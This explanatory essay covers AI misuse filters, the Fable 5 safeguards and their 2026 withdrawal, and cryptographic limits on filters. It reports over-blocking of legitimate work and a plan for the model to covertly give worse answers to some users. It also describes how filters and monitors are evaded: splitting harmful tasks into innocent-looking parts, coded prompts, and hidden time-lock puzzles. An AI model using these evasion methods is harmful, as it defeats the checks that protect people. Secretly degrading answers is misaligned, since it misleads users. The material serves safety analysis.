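Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but with a different rule for the first stage. The probe itself accepts prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high scores, and only the uncertain ones go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. The cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Google has since put probes against cyberattacks into its public Gemini products, so Anthropic is not the only developer to find them practical.

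A probe may be harder to evade than a separate classifier, because it reads the activations of the same model that must interpret the disguised request. Anthropic argues this about its own probes. But Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence. They see probes as a supplement to measures that act on users as well as on individual prompts.

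## What filters cost legitimate users

Harmful requests are so rare that most of the exchanges blocked by even an accurate filter are legitimate. In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The filter blocks 95 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 legitimate ones. If the provider halves the false positive rate, the filter still blocks about 5,000 legitimate exchanges.

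In the first case, fewer than 1% of the blocks are correct. If b is the harmful share of all exchanges, r the share of harmful exchanges that the filter catches, and f the false positive rate, the share of correct blocks is

r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

For half the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate f would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. Anthropic's probe-and-classifier system, which screens only for help with weapons, refused about 1 in 2,000 exchanges in live traffic.

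The provider can also lower the filter's threshold to miss fewer harmful exchanges. Suppose it now catches 99 of the 100 but flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It blocks about 90,000 more legitimate exchanges to stop four more harmful ones, or 22,500 for each. That may be worthwhile if one harmful answer could help someone shut down a power grid, but not if the answer would only contain an insult.

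### The safety margin

Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A vulnerability is a flaw an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it.

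Much work in cybersecurity is dual use, meaning that it can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic divides it into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't find | Block for general users |
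| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The safety margin consists of benign and low-risk requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Classifiers make most of their mistakes on borderline requests, so Anthropic sets the threshold to let through only requests that look clearly safe. The margin also makes minor jailbreaks less useful, because a trick that makes a request look slightly safer may only unlock something harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier model.

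### Fallback to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system normally passes it to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal, and reported that more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback. Because a session can contain many exchanges, the share of exchanges flagged can be lower than the share of sessions with a fallback. If every session had 20 independent exchanges, a fallback in 5% of sessions would mean that the classifiers flagged about 0.26% of exchanges.

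Filters affect some users much more than the average user. At first, most requests to Fable 5 about biology and chemistry triggered a fallback. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" did so the day after launch, though the same question later received a normal answer. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a security research team at IBM, complained that the model rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, said that a request to write secure code set off the safeguards.

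For such users, the fallback can cancel the benefit of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 reports that the model performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers flagged those tasks so consistently.

Some ordinary technical work suffers too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The models have identical weights, so Fable 5.1's stricter safeguards probably explain much of the difference. The model's own refusals add little to the problem. In a test without the extra classifiers, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API, and 0.34% of them with the Claude.ai system prompt.

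A fallback also has to be visible, or users cannot tell why an answer is poor. Anthropic originally planned to have Fable 5 give worse answers to users who asked for help developing leading language models, without telling them. Researchers objected that this would distort their tests and make the model hard to trust. The day after launch, Anthropic agreed to send such requests openly to Opus 4.8 instead.

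Business customers also lost some privacy. Anthropic required them to let it keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days so it could investigate new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It has since developed a system in which customers store this data on their own infrastructure.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary about the problem. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026), the White House then asked the National Security Agency for a review, and the agency concluded that the model's guardrails could be removed.

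On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

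Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the bypass narrow. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that if the government treated every such finding as a reason for a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It later tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

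Officials described a much more serious problem. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

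The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had responded. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Another official said export controls were a last resort after hours of pleading, according to the privacy association IAPP. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

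Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that these answers gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but it does not show that the same technique would have failed on a more dangerous request. However, the claim about full cyber abilities came without published test results, and Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The public evidence therefore fits a narrow bypass better than a broad one, although the government may have had secret evidence.

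Many security researchers sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she found that the study's researchers had asked three Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, and the researchers needed a manual, multi-step process to get scripts that tested whether a patch worked. Moussouris argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day.

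Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They also complained that Fable 5's guardrails were so sensitive that the model could not help with basic defensive tasks. Moussouris warned that any fix for the reported bypass would make the model less useful to defenders.

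The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. It also says the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it does not measure how well the classifier would stop others.

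As Moussouris had predicted, the fix affected legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Developers report in it-daily's *False Positives* that a request to find unused code caused a fallback. Low-level projects in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could be enough to trigger the classifier. "Unsafe" is a Rust keyword that some programmers can hardly avoid.

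### Changes after the return

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, described the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new data. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing across its products. Users now have much less trouble asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, before the change, some users had seen harmless sessions stop partway through a task.

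In a later announcement, Anthropic applies the 85% figure only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Fable 5.1 followed in September with a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, because the model was more capable. Yet Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, partly because the classifiers are no longer meant to block any user from looking for vulnerabilities in source code. They still block the same search in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not.

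Anthropic told users of its coding agent to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this reduction comes from the new policy, so it does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 did.

The new policy permits much of what alarmed the government in June. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to test Fable 5.1 on code with known flaws. The attacker got the model to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, both of which the policy allows. It did not get the model to produce any working exploits.

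Anthropic's capability tests support blocking requests to write exploits while allowing searches for vulnerabilities. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 found vulnerabilities in open-source software in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Opus 5 at 79.4%. But in a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in only 52.4%. Access to Mythos 5.1 rather than Opus 5 would therefore help an attacker much more with writing exploits than with finding flaws.

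Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps the fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged requests normally go to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, although Opus 5.5 is already available. If the fallback model stays the same while the main model improves, users lose more each time a request is wrongly flagged.

### Why capability makes dual use harder

A more capable model can give more help to an attacker whose request gets past the filter, so the provider has a stronger reason to widen the safety margin by blocking more borderline requests. But legitimate users, such as researchers, also lose more when their requests are wrongly blocked, because the model could have given them more help too.

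The restricted area can grow, as it has in biology. Before Fable 5, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It came to doubt that this was enough, partly because models could now carry out real scientific tasks. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

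Harmless research can also require dangerous materials. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to present dangerous work as this kind of research.

Better classifiers can reduce mistakes that come from misreading a request, but some requests contain too little information for a correct decision. A penetration tester and a criminal might ask for the same exploit in the same words. The difference is whether the system's owner has given permission, which the prompt may omit or state falsely.

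Attackers can also divide a harmful task into parts that each have a legitimate use. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that in 10 sessions, the testers split the task into requests that were defensive or educational on their own. Four of these sessions led to an exploit, but only with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. To block such split requests with a filter alone, a provider might also have to block bug fixes, tests and explanations that ordinary programmers need.

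### Vetted access

A provider can check who is asking as well as what the prompt contains. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved organisations models with reduced safeguards for work on systems they have permission to protect, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The programme first covered Opus and Sonnet models, and security teams can now also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.2. A similar programme for the life sciences relaxes only the biology safeguards.

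Vetting users makes the base-rate problem less severe. If few approved users are malicious, the provider can raise the threshold for blocking their requests, avoiding many false positives while missing few harmful requests. It can keep the lower threshold for everyone else. This works only if vetting excludes attackers and approved users keep their accounts secure.

The filters still affect legitimate users who have not been able to join. A student or an independent researcher may have no organisation to vouch for them, and users outside the United States have sometimes had to wait. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only certain US organisations had access.

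Anthropic also offers enterprise customers some of the benefit of the stronger model, Mythos 5.1, without unrestricted access to it. Its Claude Security product uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities and suggest patches for a person to review.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in late June, it first offered the models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic had made Fable 5 available to everyone but diverted requests on certain subjects. OpenAI's partners did not have to accept such a broad filter as a condition of access, but everyone else had to wait, including people with no interest in hacking or biology. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

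OpenAI also uses filters, but a second stage checks whatever the first one flags, so a legitimate question about biology won't necessarily be refused. OpenAI appears to have a separate model for security work, since Anthropic's comparison for Fable 5.2 uses GPT-6 Cyber for the cybersecurity test and GPT-6 Astra for most others.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The June dispute also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. If a developer has to stop every minor bypass, it may keep widening its filters and so block more legitimate requests. Anthropic therefore began to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

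The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and breadth is how many different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The total determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is automatically CJS-0. Assessors can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical and previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

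Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have scored higher than it would today, when every scanner detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero. By the same reasoning, the bypass Amazon reported would score at or near zero if Anthropic's tests of other models are representative of what the technique could do.

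Measuring how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools helps developers avoid blocking things that attackers can already do. But it can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If several companies release slightly stronger models in turn, jailbreaking each one may add little to what the earlier ones already offer, even as attackers' total capabilities grow.

The score also depends on who assigns it. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond to jailbreaks of its own models, so it has an interest in low scores. Its statement that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 covers only the top level of the scale.

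## When the filter is weaker than the model it guards

To be affordable on every request, a filter must cost much less to run than the model it protects, so most guard models are far smaller and usually recognise less. If the guarded model can read an obscure language or work through complicated instructions and the filter can't, an attacker can write a request that only the guarded model can interpret. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that, for some models, this gap allows attacks that no fast filter can detect.

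### The price of keeping pace

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. The table uses this figure to compare two policies across three invented models. Under the first, the provider uses a guard a tenth the size of each model. Under the second, it uses the same 8-billion-parameter guard for all three.

| Guarded model (parameters) | Guard at a tenth of the size | Operations per token for that guard | Computing added by a fixed 8-billion guard |
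|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 20% |
| 400 billion | 40 billion | 80 billion | 2% |
| 4 trillion | 400 billion | 800 billion | 0.2% |

The guard that grows with the model always adds about 10% to the computing for each token it reads, but the provider's bill for it rises a hundredfold from the first row to the last. In the last row, the guard is as large as the model in the second row. A larger guard also tends to mean a longer wait, because it has to finish reading the prompt before the answer can begin. The fixed guard becomes a negligible expense as the model grows, but it also becomes smaller relative to the model.

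Providers seem to accept filters much smaller than the models they guard. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the published version of the same work, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) point out that Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, while models such as GPT-5 are significantly larger. They attribute this partly to the delay and cost of very large guards. A provider that built a filter as capable as the model would have to make the filter itself safe, and might then no longer need the untrusted model.

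### Time-lock puzzles

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message "to the future". Anyone can open the message, but only after a set amount of computation. The sender can make the puzzle quickly, but the recipient must carry out a long chain of steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed up the work.

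In the original version, the recipient starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender has a shortcut because they chose n by multiplying two primes, 7 and 11. Anyone who knows the primes can divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and use the remainder, 4, as the exponent instead. This gives the same result, 2⁴ = 16.

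Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can recover them from n in a practical time. If t is a billion, the recipient needs a billion squarings in a row, while the sender needs only a few thousand multiplications. Nobody has found another shortcut in decades of trying, though nobody has proved that none exists. A large quantum computer could break this version. Newer versions rest on a different problem that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues' original proof uses the squaring version.

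### Prompts that a fast filter cannot tell apart

Ball and colleagues consider a provider that does not trust its model and builds an input filter for it. While training the filter, the provider can try any prompt on the model and see the result. In use, the filter receives only the prompt and cannot access the model's weights. It must also let innocent prompts through, so it can't simply block everything.

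One can prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. A source is sufficiently varied if its prompts involve many unpredictable choices, as the questions of millions of chatbot users do. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

Ordinary text contains many arbitrary choices of wording, which can carry hidden information. The proof constructs a harmful prompt that reads like an innocent one, but whose seemingly random choices encode a time-lock puzzle containing the real request. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. An unsolved puzzle looks random, so a filter that could tell the two kinds of prompt apart would provide a faster way to break the puzzle, which the proof assumes is impossible.

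The attacker and the model don't need to share a secret. The model answers nearly all innocent prompts exactly as an ordinary model would, so routine testing is unlikely to expose it. Ball and colleagues prove that two other versions defeat even filters slower than the model. One uses a secret key shared by the attacker and the model, and the other uses the model's public key.

If the model takes about t steps, the formal theorem rules out filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that the proof does not specify. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would rule out filters that take far fewer than a million. A filter with a tenth of the model's running time might also fail, but proving this would require a stronger assumption about the puzzle. The published paper concludes that filtering needs computing resources "comparable to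 those used for the LLM itself", which is more than the theorem establishes.

The steps that matter are those that must happen one after another, and a language model takes most of them by writing tokens. A guard that gives its verdict in a single token takes far fewer sequential steps than a model that first reasons for 10,000 tokens, even if both have the same number of parameters. The gap between guard and model can therefore widen when the model reasons for longer, as well as when it gets bigger.

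### Judging or rewriting the text

An output filter has more information than a prompt filter because it receives both the prompt and the answer. But Ball and colleagues prove a limit on output filters that holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. For any ordinary model whose answers are varied enough, they construct a second model and a measure of harm under which the first model's answers are harmless and the second's are harmful. No efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart.

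This is possible because neither the model nor the filter has access to the measure of harm, which represents an answer's eventual effects in the world and may take far more computation than either has. The paper's example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. If a filter can easily recognise harm in the text, as with a plain recipe for a weapon, the theorem does not apply. The relevant comparison is between the filter and the user, who can spend weeks unlocking something that the filter had to judge in a second.

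In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) describe this construction as a covert channel. In the proof, the model and the measure of harm are designed together, so that one can pass the other a message that the filter can't detect. Under their definitions, such a model would count as faulty even without an attacker. They also prove that when an answering system and a separate filter each meet their definitions of correct and secure behaviour, the combination does too. But they accept that the filter may have to be about as complex as the system it checks.

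Their objection considerably narrows the theorem's scope. It leaves open how well a filter can work against a model that was not designed to deceive it. This is the usual situation for a provider that trained the model itself.

Some defences rewrite the prompt to try to remove whatever makes a jailbreak work. Ball and colleagues connect these defences to watermarks, hidden statistical signals that mark a text as coming from a particular model. If a watermark survives every edit the filter can make, an attacker can put one in a prompt, and a specially constructed model can respond to it with harmful output. The formal result requires the attacker and the model to share a secret key, and it depends on how much the filter may change the prompt. No known watermark survives all edits, so the result does not rule out a filter that paraphrases prompts thoroughly. However, thorough paraphrasing can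 also change what an honest user meant.

### From existence to practice

Ball and colleagues called their model's behaviour contrived. The model looks for a puzzle in each prompt, solves it and obeys the instruction inside, and developers have no obvious reason to want a model that does this. The theorems prove that such models can exist, but they don't estimate how many real models have similar weaknesses or how often an attack on them would succeed.

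The paper offers three replies. First, if a regulator or another outside body imposes a filter without access to a model's weights, the filter has to work for every possible model, so a single exception defeats the guarantee. Second, some models have behaved differently in training and in deployment, so strange hidden behaviour is not purely hypothetical. Third, weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have later caused real losses. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million by exploiting a seemingly far-fetched flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

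The point about guarantees is sound, but it applies only to guarantees. A filter that stops 99% of attacks is consistent with the theorem. The Ethereum case shows that a contrived weakness can become a real one, though nobody has counted the contrived weaknesses that never did. The proof rules out a fast filter that works for all models. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the proof by presenting the results as holding for any filter-based system.

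Ball and colleagues also ran small experiments, in which Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts and ShieldGemma let through 79%. When the prompts were written in simple codes, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88% and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%. The guards missed many jailbreaks, but this is weak evidence for the theory because Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, was larger than two of the three models it protected, which had 3 billion and 7 billion. The guards also passed most of the answers to the prompts they had missed, but some of those answers may have been harmless.

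In a follow-up study, coded requests got past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots, including Gemini and DeepSeek. These requests exploited a real gap in ability, since the models could decode text that the filters could not. However, coded text looks odd, and a provider can train a filter to block it or decode it first, whereas the prompts in the proof look completely ordinary.

A second line of theory finds a similar limit without relying on cryptography. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that if a model can produce every possible text, a perfect output filter exists only when some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rules. In general, no such algorithm exists for rules about what a program will do when it runs. Real answers have a maximum length, so the list of forbidden texts is finite and a perfect filter always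 exists in principle. The proof doesn't show that this filter would be practical to run, and Amer and colleagues say Ball and colleagues' results address that question.

Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error. But a low average is not enough when attackers choose the prompts. If a request comes from an attacker with probability α, the attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter with probability σ, and each such answer does at least λ of damage, then

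expected damage per request ≥ α · σ · λ

Suppose one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, a tenth of the attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is at least $1 per request, even if the filter makes almost no mistakes on ordinary traffic. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules set a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and kind of attacker, instead of demanding that a system never produce a given output.

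With agents, a provider can sometimes avoid judging text. If a monitor observes every action and can stop any of them, it can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions, such as sending a payment. The ban doesn't help when each action is ordinary and the harm is in the content, for instance in what a program writes to a file.

### Access to the model's internals

The theorems cover only filters that work from outside the model, whereas an activation probe reads the results of the model's own computation. In the proof about prompts, the model has to unlock the harmful request before it can follow it, so the request then exists somewhere in the model's internal state. A probe reading that state would not need to solve the puzzle. In the proof about outputs, a probe could in principle detect the harmful content before the model locks it.

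That makes detection possible but doesn't guarantee it. The probe would have to read the right activations at the right moment, and its training data would have to prepare it for a request in an unfamiliar form. Kramár and colleagues found that attackers who adapted to their probes still succeeded about as often. If the model has not worked out the harmful consequences either, its activations may contain nothing for the probe to find. A dishonest developer could also conceal a weakness. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how a contractor could build a backdoor into a client's system and sell the key.

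Ball and colleagues conclude from the limits on outside filters that government auditors should have access to a model's weights. Access removes the obstacle described in the proofs, but auditors would still need methods for interpreting what they find.

A retrained model still needs such checks if retraining makes harmful answers rarer but not impossible. Wolf and colleagues' theorem on prompt length has the same condition. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) analyses this combination, in which post-training leaves every output possible and filters with limited computing power have to catch the harmful ones that still occur.

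### Letting the model judge itself

The simplest way to close the gap in ability is to use the guarded model as its own filter. The filter can then decode anything the model can, and it improves whenever the provider upgrades the model. In the RAIN experiments, larger models were much better than small ones at recognising harm in their own text.

The extra computation needed for a model to check its own answers depends on the arrangement. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens and the answer has 500. If a second copy of the model reads both, it processes 2,500 tokens, about as many as the first copy did, so the computation roughly doubles. The delay grows by less, because a model reads much faster than it writes. Alternatively, the system can ask the first copy for a verdict right after its answer and reuse its stored intermediate results. If the question and verdict take 100 tokens, this adds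 only about 4% to the tokens processed. But the whole jailbreak is still in the context, where it can influence the verdict as it influenced the answer.

A fresh copy of the model also has to read the jailbreak, though with instructions to classify the text instead of obeying it. Because the copies have the same training, they probably fail on many of the same attacks. If the model answers 5% of attacks and an independent judge misses 5% of those answers, 0.25% of attacks succeed. If the judge misses the same attacks the model answers, all 5% succeed. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made different mistakes, which suggests that some variety is worth the extra resources.

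When a model acts as its own filter, it is exempt from the theorem about prompts only if it has as much time to judge as it has to answer, and a one-token verdict doesn't allow that much time. The theorem about outputs still applies, because it also covers filters stronger than the model.

A cascade that sent only 5% of requests to a full-size judge would reduce the added computing from about 100% to little more than 5%. But its small first-stage filter would pass the prompts in the proof because they look innocent. The provider could also send a random 5% of requests to the judge. An attacker who made 20 attempts would then have a 64% chance of having at least one checked, though attempts before that check might already have succeeded.

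Ball and colleagues conclude from their results that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. They apply this to a proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that could monitor more dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a monitor must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, so Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted system. One possible answer is that monitoring is a narrower job, and a model that is good at recognising dangerous plans may still be worse than the untrusted system at writing software or running a laboratory.

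### Harm spread over several answers

Even a filter as capable as the model can fail if it judges one answer at a time. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a harmful text w as a set of pieces joined by a structure S:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

A harmful program can be built from harmless pieces. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that also occur in ordinary software. If a user requests these functions in separate conversations, the filter checks each one without access to the others or to the overall structure. Unlike the cryptographic results, this problem doesn't require a specially constructed model or a gap in computing power.

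Even a filter that permits only two answers can leak a forbidden text, because each answer can convey one bit. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 answers. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no output filter can guarantee against such leaks unless it restricts the model so severely that the model is of little use.

How much an attacker gains depends on what they already know. Someone who assembles a text from single letters must know the text beforehand, so the model contributes nothing. The danger is greatest when the pieces are hard to produce but easy to combine. Glukhov and colleagues say the practical risk must be assessed case by case, and they recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling access and monitoring users as well as text.

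In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations, dividing the work into small tasks that looked like defensive security. Anthropic identified the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

### Tracking misuse across accounts

For *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a test version of a distributed attack and a monitor to detect it. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, divided hard cybersecurity exercises among GPT-5.2 agents without giving any of them the full objective. It solved 37% to 40% of the exercises this way, and none alone. A standard monitor that judged each conversation separately caught almost all attacks contained in one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over several.

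One monitor gives each request a suspicion score, converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to a cluster of similar conversations from any account. When several moderately suspicious conversations accumulate in a cluster, a language model reviews them together. Comparing each request with a few thousand clusters takes far less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and the monitor added negligible delay to about 99% of requests. GPT-4.1 mini did both the scoring and the reviewing, although it is weaker than the agents it monitored, so collecting evidence across conversations can partly make up for a less capable judge.

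The improvement was moderate. The table compares the two monitors at similar false positive rates, with different amounts of harmless traffic around the attacks.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
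| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user identities. They found ways to spread one attack across several clusters, so Brown and colleagues changed the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same prompt even after switching accounts. An attacker who thoroughly disguises each part of a task can still complete some of it.

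Even the lowest false positive rate in the table, 1.47%, is far too high for automatic refusals on a large service. It is about 29 times the rate Anthropic reports for its weapons classifiers, though part of that difference comes from the test's strict policy, which banned every exploit exercise. Real traffic contains many more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as that number rises.

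A provider could use the flags to decide which accounts to investigate instead, but investigations take time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) counts a detection as successful only if it comes after the first evidence of harm and no later than the harmful act. Agents often do damage before they finish a task, for example by collecting passwords several steps earlier, so an investigator may have very little time to act.

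## Whether defences have improved as models have grown

"Scaling" can refer to giving a model more parameters, letting it reason for longer before it answers, or putting more work into its safeguards. A new release usually combines all three, so comparing last year's chatbot with this year's doesn't show which change made jailbreaks harder. Studies that look at them separately suggest that extra parameters do little by themselves, longer reasoning helps in some situations, and most of the progress has come from work on safeguards.

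### More parameters

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most of the tests used versions that classify text, for instance as spam or not spam, so the results are relevant to guard models as well as chatbots. The attacks added a short string to each text. The study counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that errors it would have made anyway were not attributed to a lack of robustness.

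In models without safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. When the models judged film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the models compared the lengths of two words.

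In the one test that used chatbots, larger Qwen2.5 models kept refusing under attack more often than smaller ones. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, because larger models learn more from each training example.

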